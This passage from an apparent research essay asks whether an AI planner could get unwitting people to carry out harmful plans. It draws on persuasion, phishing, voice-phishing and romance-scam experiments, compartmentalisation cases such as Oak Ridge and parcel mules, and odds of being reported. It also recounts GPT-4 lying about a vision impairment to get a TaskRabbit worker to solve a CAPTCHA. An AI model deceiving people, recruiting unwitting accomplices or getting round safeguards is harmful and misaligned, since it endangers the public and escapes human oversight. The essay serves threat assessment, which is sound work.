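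Milgram's volunteers also had about an hour to decide. Someone who receives instructions over several weeks can think them over, mention them to a friend or look up the client's name. But a planner with weeks available can build up a routine, whereas Milgram's experimenter had to get volunteers from the first switch to the last in one session. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, because no ethics board would approve the experiment that could settle it.

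Milgram's figures probably overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger because an unfamiliar voice or a chatbot told them to. They may well understate how many would carry out a harmful task unknowingly, because his volunteers could hear the learner scream and an unwitting person would have no such warning. For a dull errand with no visible victim, Hofling's nurses and the Mechanical Turk workers are better guides, and neither group gives much reason to expect widespread refusal.

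The difference between the rates matters more when a plan depends on several particular people, such as the night manager of one warehouse and the driver on one route. If five such people decide independently and each has a 92.5% chance of complying, all five will comply about 68% of the time. If each has a 22.5% chance, all five will comply about 0.06% of the time. These odds don't apply if the planner can replace anyone who refuses.

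The danger a refusal poses to the plan depends on what the person does next, which a compliance rate does not measure. According to Milgram's notes, none of the volunteers who defied the experimenter insisted that he end the experiment or left the room to check on the learner.

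## Whether AI can move people to act

A planner that works through a screen might try to influence people in three ways. It might try to change what they think, for example about a housing policy. It might try to get them to do something easy and apparently harmless, such as signing a petition, or something costly or suspicious, such as sending away their savings or leaving an unmarked box in a station. Researchers have thoroughly tested whether AI systems can change opinions, and have tested fairly well whether they can prompt small acts. Ethics rules prevent researchers from testing most costly or suspicious acts, so the evidence mainly concerns easier requests than a harmful plan might require.

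### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

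The human persuaders had a good chance to win. One group was ordinary online workers, and another was the best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a tournament. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the proposals they expected to argue best, and paid them to prepare. The fourth group was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The top performer in every group except the ordinary workers won £1,000.

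| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

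When the researchers went back to 2,782 of these people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the humans. A planner that needed someone to hold an opinion for months would probably have to keep talking to them, but it would not have to if it needed only a single act the same afternoon.

### Speed and the number of claims

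The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to help the debaters catch up by giving 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made about 54% more factual claims, but their results improved by only one point, which could be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

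The researchers also had a version of the AI write at the debaters' speed and length. With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

This suggests that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more, not because it was better at handling people. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The claims also did not have to be true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think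 the partner had made things up.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation across 13 groups that may have differed in other ways.

A planner posing as a human client would risk revealing itself if it sent 300 well-informed words in a second. People found the slowed-down AI more humanlike than the fast one. An AI that wrote slowly to hide what it was would lose its persuasive advantage over a trained debater, but it would still be about as persuasive and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

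### Petitions and small donations

People can change their minds about a policy without acting on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also get people to give away money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. After talking with a canvasser or the AI, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

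People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, on average, than the control group. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, so the increase with the AI was more than three times as large. That ratio is imprecise because the increase with canvassers could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is better established. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more each.

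The canvassers had to type, so the experiment does not show that AI would outperform canvassers who speak to people face to face. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and found no detectable effect from the earlier conversation, whether it was with the AI or a canvasser.

Much of the same team had already tested whether AI could get people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers instructed the models to hide that they were trying to persuade. To sign, people had to enter their real name and email address on a separate website. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage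 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. A version that could draw on all seven of the other strategies tested, from emotional appeals to making a concrete plan, raised it by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

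This makes the speed result harder to apply to a planner. Slowing the AI down removed its advantage at changing opinions, where facts mattered most, but the donation experiment did not test a slowed AI. If facts matter less for getting people to act, a planner that wrote short messages at human speed might keep most of its advantage.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from those who did. It seems to have been better at getting supporters to act than at getting opponents to do something they disliked. Very few people would support an attack, but a planner that hid it would only need people who supported the false purpose it gave them, and many people would do a small favour for a charity they liked. The finding is also relevant to the few people who might knowingly help an AI system, because they would already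 be sympathetic.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers paid people to talk to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people's attention may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right persuasion technique. A stranger who messages someone has to get a reply before factual claims can persuade them.

### Emails from strangers

Phishing emails pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a link or reveal information. To work, they first have to get the recipient's attention. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four kinds of email on 101 people, with results that first appeared in 2024. Of the people sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails tailored to each recipient by human experts, 54% for those tailored by AI alone, and 56% for those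 tailored by AI with human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so these rates are rough, and the AI emails could have been clearly more or less effective than the experts' emails.

A much larger test gave lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university during its security training. About 10% clicked when AI had tailored the email using public information, compared with about 4% for generic emails. A human researcher, who spent seven minutes on each email, got clicks from 24 of the 99 people reached.

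The rate could have dropped from 54% because the university had warned its staff a week earlier that phishing emails were coming, or because Czybik and colleagues used small AI models that an attacker could run privately. But the rate for human-written emails also fell by more than half, which suggests that the setting explains much of the difference.

The study's main estimate, that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, is probably too high. All the tailored emails went to staff the researchers had found some information about online, while most of the generic ones went to staff they had found nothing about. Among staff with public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much the researchers had found. The people with the most public information were the least likely to click on an AI-tailored email, so knowing more about someone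 did not necessarily help.

Even so, the AI emails were far cheaper. Each cost about three cents, or around 30 cents per click, while the human researcher spent about 29 minutes per click. A fraud gang or an AI planner that doesn't care who responds could do very well with emails less than half as effective as a person's. A planner that needs a particular employee to click would do better to have a person write the email.

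The one small test available does not show that older people are more likely to fall for AI-written phishing emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 of these emails to 108 volunteers from seniors' groups in California, and 12 people clicked. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, so they may have been more careful than usual.

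A click is also a very small act. These studies count people who opened a link, and some of them might have stopped if the next page had asked for a password or a payment.

### Telephone calls from an AI

An AI system can also try to get private information from people by phone. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues had 240 people play a secretary at an invented company. Each answered three phone calls without knowing that an AI system was making them. In one of the calls, the AI posed as someone with a plausible reason to want private information, such as a computer support specialist who needed the secretary's password. It got the information from 124 people, or 52%.

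Warnings helped, but many people still gave the information away. When the instructions only told people to be professional, 46 of 60 gave it away. The strongest warning, a video explaining that criminals had already tricked the company by telephone and that staff had a duty to protect its information, reduced this to 20 of 60.

The result is hard to apply to a real office because both the password and the job were fictional. A real secretary could lose her job over a mistake, while someone playing a secretary may think being helpful is the point of the exercise. But the players took the instructions seriously enough to become more careful as the warnings grew stronger. The AI models in this trial date from 2023, and newer ones would probably handle a telephone call better.

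Of the 116 people who didn't give the information away, 48 politely offered to transfer the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email. Both are good defences against a dishonest caller, because they bring in another person or leave a record. Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because people had more time to become suspicious or because suspicious people asked more questions.

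### A week of messages

Romance scammers spend weeks winning a target's trust before they ask for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could win trust in the same way. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI system instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

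That is about ten people compared with four. Since the same volunteers received both requests, the difference would be statistically reliable only if nearly everyone who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI. The requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as part of their ordinary jobs, so a professional scammer might have done better.

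The trust ratings are better evidence than the installations. Volunteers rated the AI partner significantly higher on emotional trust and connection, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another said talking to it was "almost addictive".

The AI managed this without the advantage it had in the opinion experiments. It wrote 10 to 30 words at a time, after delays that made it look human, and tried to be good company rather than win an argument. Its main strength seems to have been constant interest in the other person, which is hard for a tired human with other work to keep up. When it forgot a volunteer's name, it blamed its bad memory, and people accepted the excuse. One volunteer asked whether it was using AI to answer. It said it was typing between work projects, which convinced the volunteer that it was a real programmer.

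This trial is closer to the long management of a recruit than any other experiment described here. But the researchers told the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the trial does not show how many people would answer an unexpected message or still be writing a week later. Ten of the 32 people who joined dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study.

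### Costly and suspicious acts

Nothing people were asked to do in these trials would have hurt them or anyone else. The £1 came from the researchers, the app was safe and the password was invented.

Crime provides some of the missing evidence. The FBI's figures on investment fraud show that human scammers persuade people by text message to send them their savings, so neither distance nor text prevents people from making large sacrifices. If AI can match humans at winning trust and getting small favours, it might also be able to persuade people to send their savings.

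The criminals who run scam compounds seem less sure that AI can get people to act. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the compounds, most of them trafficking survivors who had worked there. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust. They then handed each target to senior specialists, who asked for the money. The insiders described this stage as too important to leave to a machine, because it required improvisation and a mistake could waste weeks of work. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said the operations used ChatGPT every day, but none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

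This is some evidence that AI was not yet good enough at the hardest stage, but there may be other reasons it wasn't used there. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to further automation, since trafficked workers were cheaper than AI. Managers who already have skilled specialists also have little reason to try AI on their most valuable targets. The interviews ended in 2025, so methods may have changed since.

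Financial fraud is also an imperfect guide to violence. A man who sends his savings to a false investment scheme expects to get rich and sees little risk to anyone else. Someone told to disable a safety alarm doesn't expect to get rich and can see that other people might get hurt. Obedience studies are closer to that situation, but in most of them a human gave the orders.

A planner could also try to lead someone to a demanding act through a series of smaller ones. One strategy in the petition study led people through increasingly specific promises before asking them to sign. It raised signing by 20.6 percentage points, about as much as most of the other strategies. This suggests that small steps aren't especially effective, but the evidence is weak because everything happened within a few minutes and the final step was only a signature. Errands that became slightly stranger over several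 weeks could have a very different effect.

### When an ordinary request is enough

A planner may not need to persuade people that an action is a good idea. The caller in the telephone trial claimed to have an ordinary reason for asking for passwords, and about half of the people believed it. Arup's employee and most of Hofling's nurses accepted an order because it seemed to come from the right person.

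Whether an act seems small, demanding or suspicious depends on what the person doing it believes. A courier who thinks a poisoned parcel contains printer ink will see delivering it as an ordinary job. A planner with a believable lie can therefore get someone to commit a harmful act with what looks like a small request. This makes experiments on small acts more relevant to harmful plans than they seem.

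They still probably overstate how easily a planner would succeed. People in the donation study were giving to a well-known charity, in a survey run by researchers. An unknown client has no such reputation, so it would have to offer payment or pose as someone people trust, such as a real company. But the courier's firm already carries parcels for strangers, so the planner would need far less trust than a romance scammer does.

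A false story may explain why a parcel needs delivering, but not why the courier should ignore a leak or go back after a security guard has turned him away. If either happened, the planner would have to persuade him to continue, and an AI that can calm someone's doubts, as the one in the romance trial did, would be more useful than one that can only write a convincing order. Giving people many factual claims worked best in the opinion experiments, but it might be a mistake here, because a courier who received 37 claims in favour of delivering a parcel would probably become suspicious of its contents.

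## Whether a harmful plan can be split into parts that look harmless

A courier who delivers a sealed parcel sees one part of somebody else's plan. Honest businesses routinely divide work this way. For example, a printer does not need to know why a customer wants 500 copies of a map. A thief could exploit this practice by phoning a locksmith, a removal firm and a storage company and having them empty a stranger's flat, while each did only its ordinary work.

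The thief's plan has three requirements. Each part needs an innocent explanation, so the locksmith has to believe that the caller has lost his keys. Someone has to coordinate the parts, which includes getting the van there after the locksmith and giving the storage company a name when it asks for one. And the people doing the work must have few chances to see the whole plan, which would fail if the removal men found the owner asleep in the bedroom.

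Splitting a plan into smaller parts usually makes each part look more innocent, but it also leaves more parts to coordinate, and a planner who isn't present has to rely on reports from people who don't know which details matter. Some acts also look strange however finely the planner divides the work. In the Kim Jong-nam case, someone had to put a liquid on a man's face, and the women accused of doing it said they had been told a false story that made it seem harmless.

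### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the best-known case of a large workforce helping to build a weapon without knowing it. The American government built the town for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, and its plants enriched uranium for the one dropped on Hiroshima. By 1945 more than 75,000 workers and family members lived there, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge*. The enrichment work took up 63% of the project's budget and three-quarters of its workforce, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* Most people at Oak Ridge knew the plants were enormous and the work had health hazards, but not what it was for. Many people on the project found out only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

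General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made sure that the parts fitted together and few other people could see how. Workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes signs and billboards warning people not to repeat what they saw or heard. A covert counterintelligence group answered to Groves on all important matters, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. He could also count on money for as long as the White House backed him, and the Espionage Act made it a crime to pass on defence secrets.

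A criminal gang or an AI system would not have any of this. Groves also had less to explain, because he could truthfully tell people that they were doing secret war work. Most of those who guessed more would have had little reason to expose it, since they wanted their own side to win. A courier told that his parcel is secret, however, has a reason to wonder what is in it.

Secrecy also hindered the work. Scientists were used to exchanging ideas freely and rebelled against the rules. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, insisted on weekly meetings because he thought they were essential for solving hard problems. Research seems harder to divide than work that only requires following instructions. An AI planner might do the research itself and leave people only the instructions, which would suit compartmentalisation. But it would have to foresee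 every difficulty, because nobody on the spot would know enough to improvise.

Groves's secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from giving the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Few plant operators at Oak Ridge could have done the same, because most did not know what they were helping to build.

### Parcel and money mules

Criminals have done something similar without state support. A money mule passes stolen money through their own bank account, and a reshipping mule receives goods bought with stolen card details and forwards them. In *Drops for Stuff*, Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015) worked with the FBI and American postal investigators to study seven reshipping websites' records from 2010 to 2015.

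The website operators advertised work from home with what looked like an ordinary shipping company. They rented their recruits to thieves, who bought phones, cameras and laptops with the stolen details and had the shops send them to the recruits' homes. The recruits repacked each parcel, added a label the criminals supplied and took it to the post office. The shop made a sale, the recruit packed a parcel and the post office carried it, so each part of the fraud looked like normal trade.

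Recruits could have noticed signs that the cover story was false. The parcels arrived addressed to people they had never met. In one case the shop's invoice priced a new games console at $399, while the customs form for its onward journey described it as used and worth $90. Recruits posted the parcels anyway, and the busiest site handled nearly 6,000 in nine months. Hao and colleagues estimated the revenue of all such scams at about $1.8 billion a year, but that estimate is fragile because they derived it from only three cardholders whose names appeared in the records of two different sites.

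The operators promised recruits wages after a month, $2,500 on one site, and stopped answering messages when the money fell due. This, rather than seeing through the job, was usually why recruits stopped after about 30 days. One recruit asked about the first payment on the second day and again on days 30, 35 and 36, and kept posting parcels in between. Hao and colleagues found no message showing that anybody had been paid. The 30 days therefore measure how long the operators could put off paying, and a recruit who was paid might have carried on for much longer.

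Some recruits became suspicious when post office clerks asked where they had got the labels. The operators fined thieves up to $1,000 for supplying labels that could prompt such questions. The clerks' questions gave recruits a reason to think about facts that had been in plain view for weeks, such as the strangers' names on the boxes.

Reshipping schemes can survive the loss of some parcels, because each parcel that arrives makes money whether or not the others do. Some recruits kept the goods, and the operators then offered the thief who had sent them free shipping for the next parcel or up to 15% of the item's value. The average recruit on the busiest site handled fewer than seven parcels. Losses are harder to absorb in a plan whose parts must all fit together. If a device needs ten components and one recruit keeps his, the other nine are no use until the planner has found another recruit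 and another component.

Even these organisers may have struggled to find enough people. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work by Florencio and others suggesting that recruiting mules is the bottleneck in online fraud. They also cite a researcher who found 177 advertisements for money mules on 80 job boards in seven weeks, so criminals could evidently overcome this shortage by advertising heavily. Software could do much of that advertising.

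A recruit who posts seven parcels is unlikely to see the pattern, but a postal service may have a better chance. On each of the three sites whose labels Hao and colleagues examined, at least 85% of the parcels went to Moscow and the area around it. Someone who saw hundreds of labels could therefore start to work out how the parcels were connected without help from the recruits.

### The parcels in the Stuttgart trial

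A German sabotage case also involved parcels. In August 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart convicted a 30-year-old Ukrainian man and acquitted two other Ukrainians, as Reuters' *German court convicts Ukrainian man over parcel bomb plot tied to Russia* reports. According to the court, the three were involved in sending two packages of spare car parts and GPS trackers from Germany to Ukraine. The trackers transmitted the packages' location along the way. The court said an unnamed Russian state entity had initiated the operation to look for opportunities for later sabotage.

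The prosecutors also said that the next step was to send parcels that would catch fire in transit, and that all three men had agreed to send them, according to UNN's *In Germany, court sentenced a Ukrainian for sabotage involving parcels*, which cites the German news agency dpa. They said the authorities uncovered the plan while the men were still preparing. The court convicted only one of the three and sentenced him to one year and three months, less than half the shortest term the prosecutors had asked for. Both he and the prosecutors could appeal. Russia has repeatedly called allegations of this kind groundless.

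News reports differ on what the court found. Simsek (2026), in *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot*, writes that the court found the man had prepared arson attacks. Reuters quotes the court as saying that he "intentionally participated in scouting potential sabotage targets". This claim is narrower, and it is safer to rely on because it is a direct quotation.

The court acquitted the other two men for lack of evidence that they had knowingly taken part in a plot. As in Kuala Lumpur, the acquittal leaves open what they knew. But it is easy to see how someone could take part in this operation innocently. Car parts are unremarkable, and people put trackers in parcels to follow where they go. If the prosecutors are right about the second stage, a courier who had already sent two harmless packages would have had little reason to look closely at the third.

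Someone would still have had to put the incendiary device into the box. Splitting the plan can hide the device from everyone who handles the parcel afterwards, but not from the person who packs it, unless that person is told another false story about what it is.

The case is less informative about recruiting strangers online. German authorities described the convicted man as a probable "throwaway agent", which Simsek explains as an untrained civilian, often recruited through social media or the messaging app Telegram, who carries out low-level surveillance or sabotage. But the court said he had acted at the request of an acquaintance from Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation. An AI system writing from an unknown account would have no such connection to the person it contacted, unless it first recruited one of that person's acquaintances or pretended to be one.

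In 2024, several parcels shipped from Lithuania exploded or caught fire in Germany, Poland and Britain. European security officials suspect that Russia was behind them, and Moscow denies it. One ignited at a logistics centre in Leipzig, and Thomas Haldenwang, who then led Germany's domestic intelligence service, said that only luck had kept it from igniting in flight. The warehouse staff and flight crews presumably had no idea what they were moving. Nobody had to give them a cover story, because carrying closed boxes for strangers is their job. This is the clearest example in this section of a dangerous step that a planner could get unwitting people to carry out without having to recruit them.

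### What crowd workers did for five cents

*Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk that tested how much it matters whether a job looks innocent. The researchers posted pairs of jobs under different client names. In the first job, they sent workers to the second, where the workers had to type out the text in a picture, and then asked them to use what they had seen. Each job paid five cents, and 1,140 people took part.

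When the workers only had to confirm that they had done the second job, 73.8% did so. In another version, the picture showed an obviously fake bank card, with a made-up number and "Card Holder" for a name, and 62.1% of the workers copied the details back to the first client as asked. When the fake card looked real, the rate fell to 32.8%.

Making the job look like theft therefore cut compliance by almost half, but a third of the workers still handed over what seemed to be a stranger's card details for five cents. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, a follow-up by Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), again found that roughly a third of workers were willing to carry out an attack. Lasecki and colleagues could not tell why the others dropped out. Some may have objected to stealing, while others may have suspected a trap or decided that five cents was not worth it.

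The researchers also tried to get workers to falsify an answer. When the handwriting in the picture was ambiguous and the first client suggested a plausible but wrong reading, 75% went along. When the picture clearly showed the word "length" and the client told them to type "sun", far fewer finished, and only 28% of the people who saw the word typed what the client wanted. The rest gave the right answer. A planner would have to allow for people who accept a job and then quietly disobey, as some of Milgram's volunteers did. Some workers also contacted the researchers about the attack.

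The study is good evidence that people do more for a stranger when they cannot see the harm, but it did not test splitting a harmful plan into parts. Each worker received a complete small task and could have worked out from that task alone whether it was wrong. None of the tasks was harmful only in combination with other people's tasks.

Lasecki and colleagues describe splitting work into such fragments mostly as a way to protect privacy. A hospital that pays strangers to type up its records can cut each record into pieces so that no worker reads the whole of it. Pieces that reveal little separately can still identify a person when someone combines them. For example, a postcode, a date of birth and a person's sex are together enough to identify 87% of Americans. Cutting up a document to hide a patient's secrets from workers would also work for hiding a client's secrets. Lasecki and colleagues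 warn, however, that workers may do a worse job when they need the missing context.

People who misuse AI systems can also split a request that a model would refuse into a series of requests that look harmless.

### Filling ten roles

The crowd workers' behaviour affects a plan with many parts much more than a plan with one. Suppose a planner approaches people one at a time to fill a role, and each person complies with chance *c*, reports the approach with chance *r*, or ignores it. If someone ignores it, the planner tries the next person, so the chance of filling the role before anyone reports is *c*/(*c* + *r*). If the plan has *k* roles and people decide independently, the chance of filling them all before anyone reports is (*c*/(*c* + *r*))^*k*.

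The table assumes that 5% of people comply. The reporting rates are also assumptions, since none of these studies measured how often people report a suspicious request.

| Number of roles | 1% of people report | 0.1% of people report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 3 | 58% | 94% |
| 10 | 16% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 55% |

With ten roles, the planner would have only a 16% chance of success if one person in a hundred reported the approach, but would probably succeed if one in a thousand did. Compliance and reporting affect the outcome only through their ratio. Doubling compliance to 10% would raise the chance of success from 16% to 39%, and so would halving the share who report. If a request looked criminal and compliance halved, roughly as it did among the crowd workers, the chance would fall from 16% to 3% even if no more people reported it.

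The formula also shows when splitting a plan helps the planner. Suppose a plan has three parts, and 1% of people would report each request. The planner then has a 58% chance of filling the roles. Dividing the same work into ten smaller parts improves that chance only if fewer than about 0.3% of people would report each new request. Above that rate, the added risk from approaching more people outweighs the benefit of making each request duller. Splitting is therefore most useful when it turns something odd into something people do every day, and it can make the plan less likely to succeed when every part remains slightly odd.

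The 82% figure leaves out other ways the plan could fail. People may become suspicious after agreeing, as the recruits did at the post office, or botch the work. If each of the ten people had a 10% chance of doing either, and any one of them could ruin the plan, the 82% would drop to about 29%. People also talk to one another. The Mechanical Turk workers in the study by Christin and colleagues compared notes on forums, where one warning could make everyone who read it less likely to comply.

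The calculation also leaves out a factor that helps the planner, which is that a report stops a plan only if the person who receives it acts on it. If the police or a marketplace acted on one report in ten, a 1% reporting rate would hinder the plan no more than a 0.1% rate, and the 16% would become 82% again. Someone who rings the police about an odd packing job may have nothing to describe that sounds like a crime. The job's innocent appearance keeps most people from reporting it, and also makes the reports that do come in easier to ignore.

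### Secrets among people who know them

This arithmetic mostly concerns recruitment. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modelled how long people can keep a secret once they share it. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories that would require many people to stay quiet, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings.

Let *p* be the chance that any one participant exposes the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and let *N* be the number of people who know it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats leaks as rare, independent events, so the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

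L = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. He deliberately counted too many people in each case, such as all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency for PRISM, because this makes each person look better at keeping secrets. The lowest estimate, from PRISM, was about four leaks per million people per year, and the estimate from the FBI case was 60 times higher.

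Even with the lowest estimate, a secret known to about 2,500 people would have a 5% chance of coming out within five years. If the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a Moon hoax, it would have had a 95% chance of coming out in less than four years.

The original formula was wrong for groups that change in size. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes acknowledged that it holds only when *N* is constant. If participants die or leave, φ changes over time, and one has to add up the risk from each moment:

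L(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(*s*) d*s*).

He used this version again in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Because of the mistake, the chance that a secret had come out, as calculated in the original paper, rose for some decades and then fell as the conspirators died. That chance cannot fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. The mistake did not affect the figures for groups of constant size.

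Some readers thought the problem was more serious. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one pointed out that statisticians had published models for risks that change over time in 1972, and that Grimes had cited no statistical journals or textbooks in the relevant part of his paper. Another was surprised that Grimes and the journal's editor seemed unconcerned about the error. The formula also oddly caps the rate at one, because Grimes uses φ, a yearly probability, as if it were a rate. As a result, his estimates for supposed conspiracies of 400,000 to more than 700,000 people all fall between three and four years. The cap makes almost no difference for small groups.

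Grimes concedes that choosing only secrets that came out may also have made *p* too high, since nobody can count the conspiracies that are still secret. His generous estimates of how many people knew make *p* lower, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The exact value of *p* is therefore a guess, but whatever its value, the risk of exposure rises with the number of people who know.

That pattern helps explain why planners compartmentalise. With Grimes's lowest estimate, a secret that 75,000 people knew for three years would have about a 55% chance of coming out, compared with about 1% if only 1,000 of them knew it. At Oak Ridge, Groves could employ a town full of people without telling them all the secret.

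The model is much less useful for predicting what unwitting executors will do. Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of the deception towards *N*. If an AI system used ten unwitting people and nobody else knew the plan, the model would put both *N* and the chance of a leak at zero. That cannot be right, because a person who does not know a secret can still report a strange smell or a client who gets angry at simple questions. An unwitting executor who rings the police is closer to an outsider who has noticed something than to a conspirator who has changed his mind, and Grimes leaves out exposure by outsiders.

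The people in his examples also worked for government agencies. They stayed silent partly to protect their careers and often because they at least partly believed in what they were doing. A stranger hired for an afternoon has neither reason to stay silent, though he also knows less that he could reveal.

Grimes also assumes that each person is equally likely to talk in any year. For unwitting people, the risk is probably highest at particular moments, such as the first request, a question from a clerk, or a news report that explains what the job was for. At Oak Ridge that news came in August 1945, after the bomb was dropped. A courier who recognises his parcel on the evening news may go straight to the police. That would be too late to stop a single attack, but it could stop a plan that needed a second delivery the next day.

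## What AI agents have done when they needed people

Whoever runs a plan made of many small jobs must find people, tell them what to do and keep them working. AI agents have tried all three, mostly in experiments where humans gave them a goal, some money and a few accounts. How much an agent did by itself therefore depends on what the organisers had already arranged.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case became public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. ARC Evals, a testing group later renamed METR, had been checking whether an early version of the model could acquire resources and copy itself. During one test, the model lied to a worker on the task marketplace TaskRabbit. In Boing Boing's brief account (2023), GPT-4 messaged the worker, who replied with a suspicious question, and the model made up an excuse.

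The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the testers helped the model. They told it to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to keep out software. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email address and a debit card with a $250 balance. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

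With this help, the model wrote a job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent him a screenshot, and he sent back the answer.

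A second puzzle appeared, and this time the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, then told him that it had a vision impairment. He solved the puzzle and received a five-star rating and a 10% tip. The puzzle had expired by the time the model returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

The essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* objects that the testers supplied both the task and the means to pay for it. This is a fair correction to the popular story, and the testers also supplied the false name. But the model itself made up the disability. Nothing in the published transcript suggested that lie to it, although ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its opening prompt, so outsiders cannot check whether the prompt encouraged secrecy.

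The worker asked a sensible question, but only after doing most of the job, and he could not check the answer. He also had little reason to refuse, since solving a puzzle for a stranger seemed harmless.

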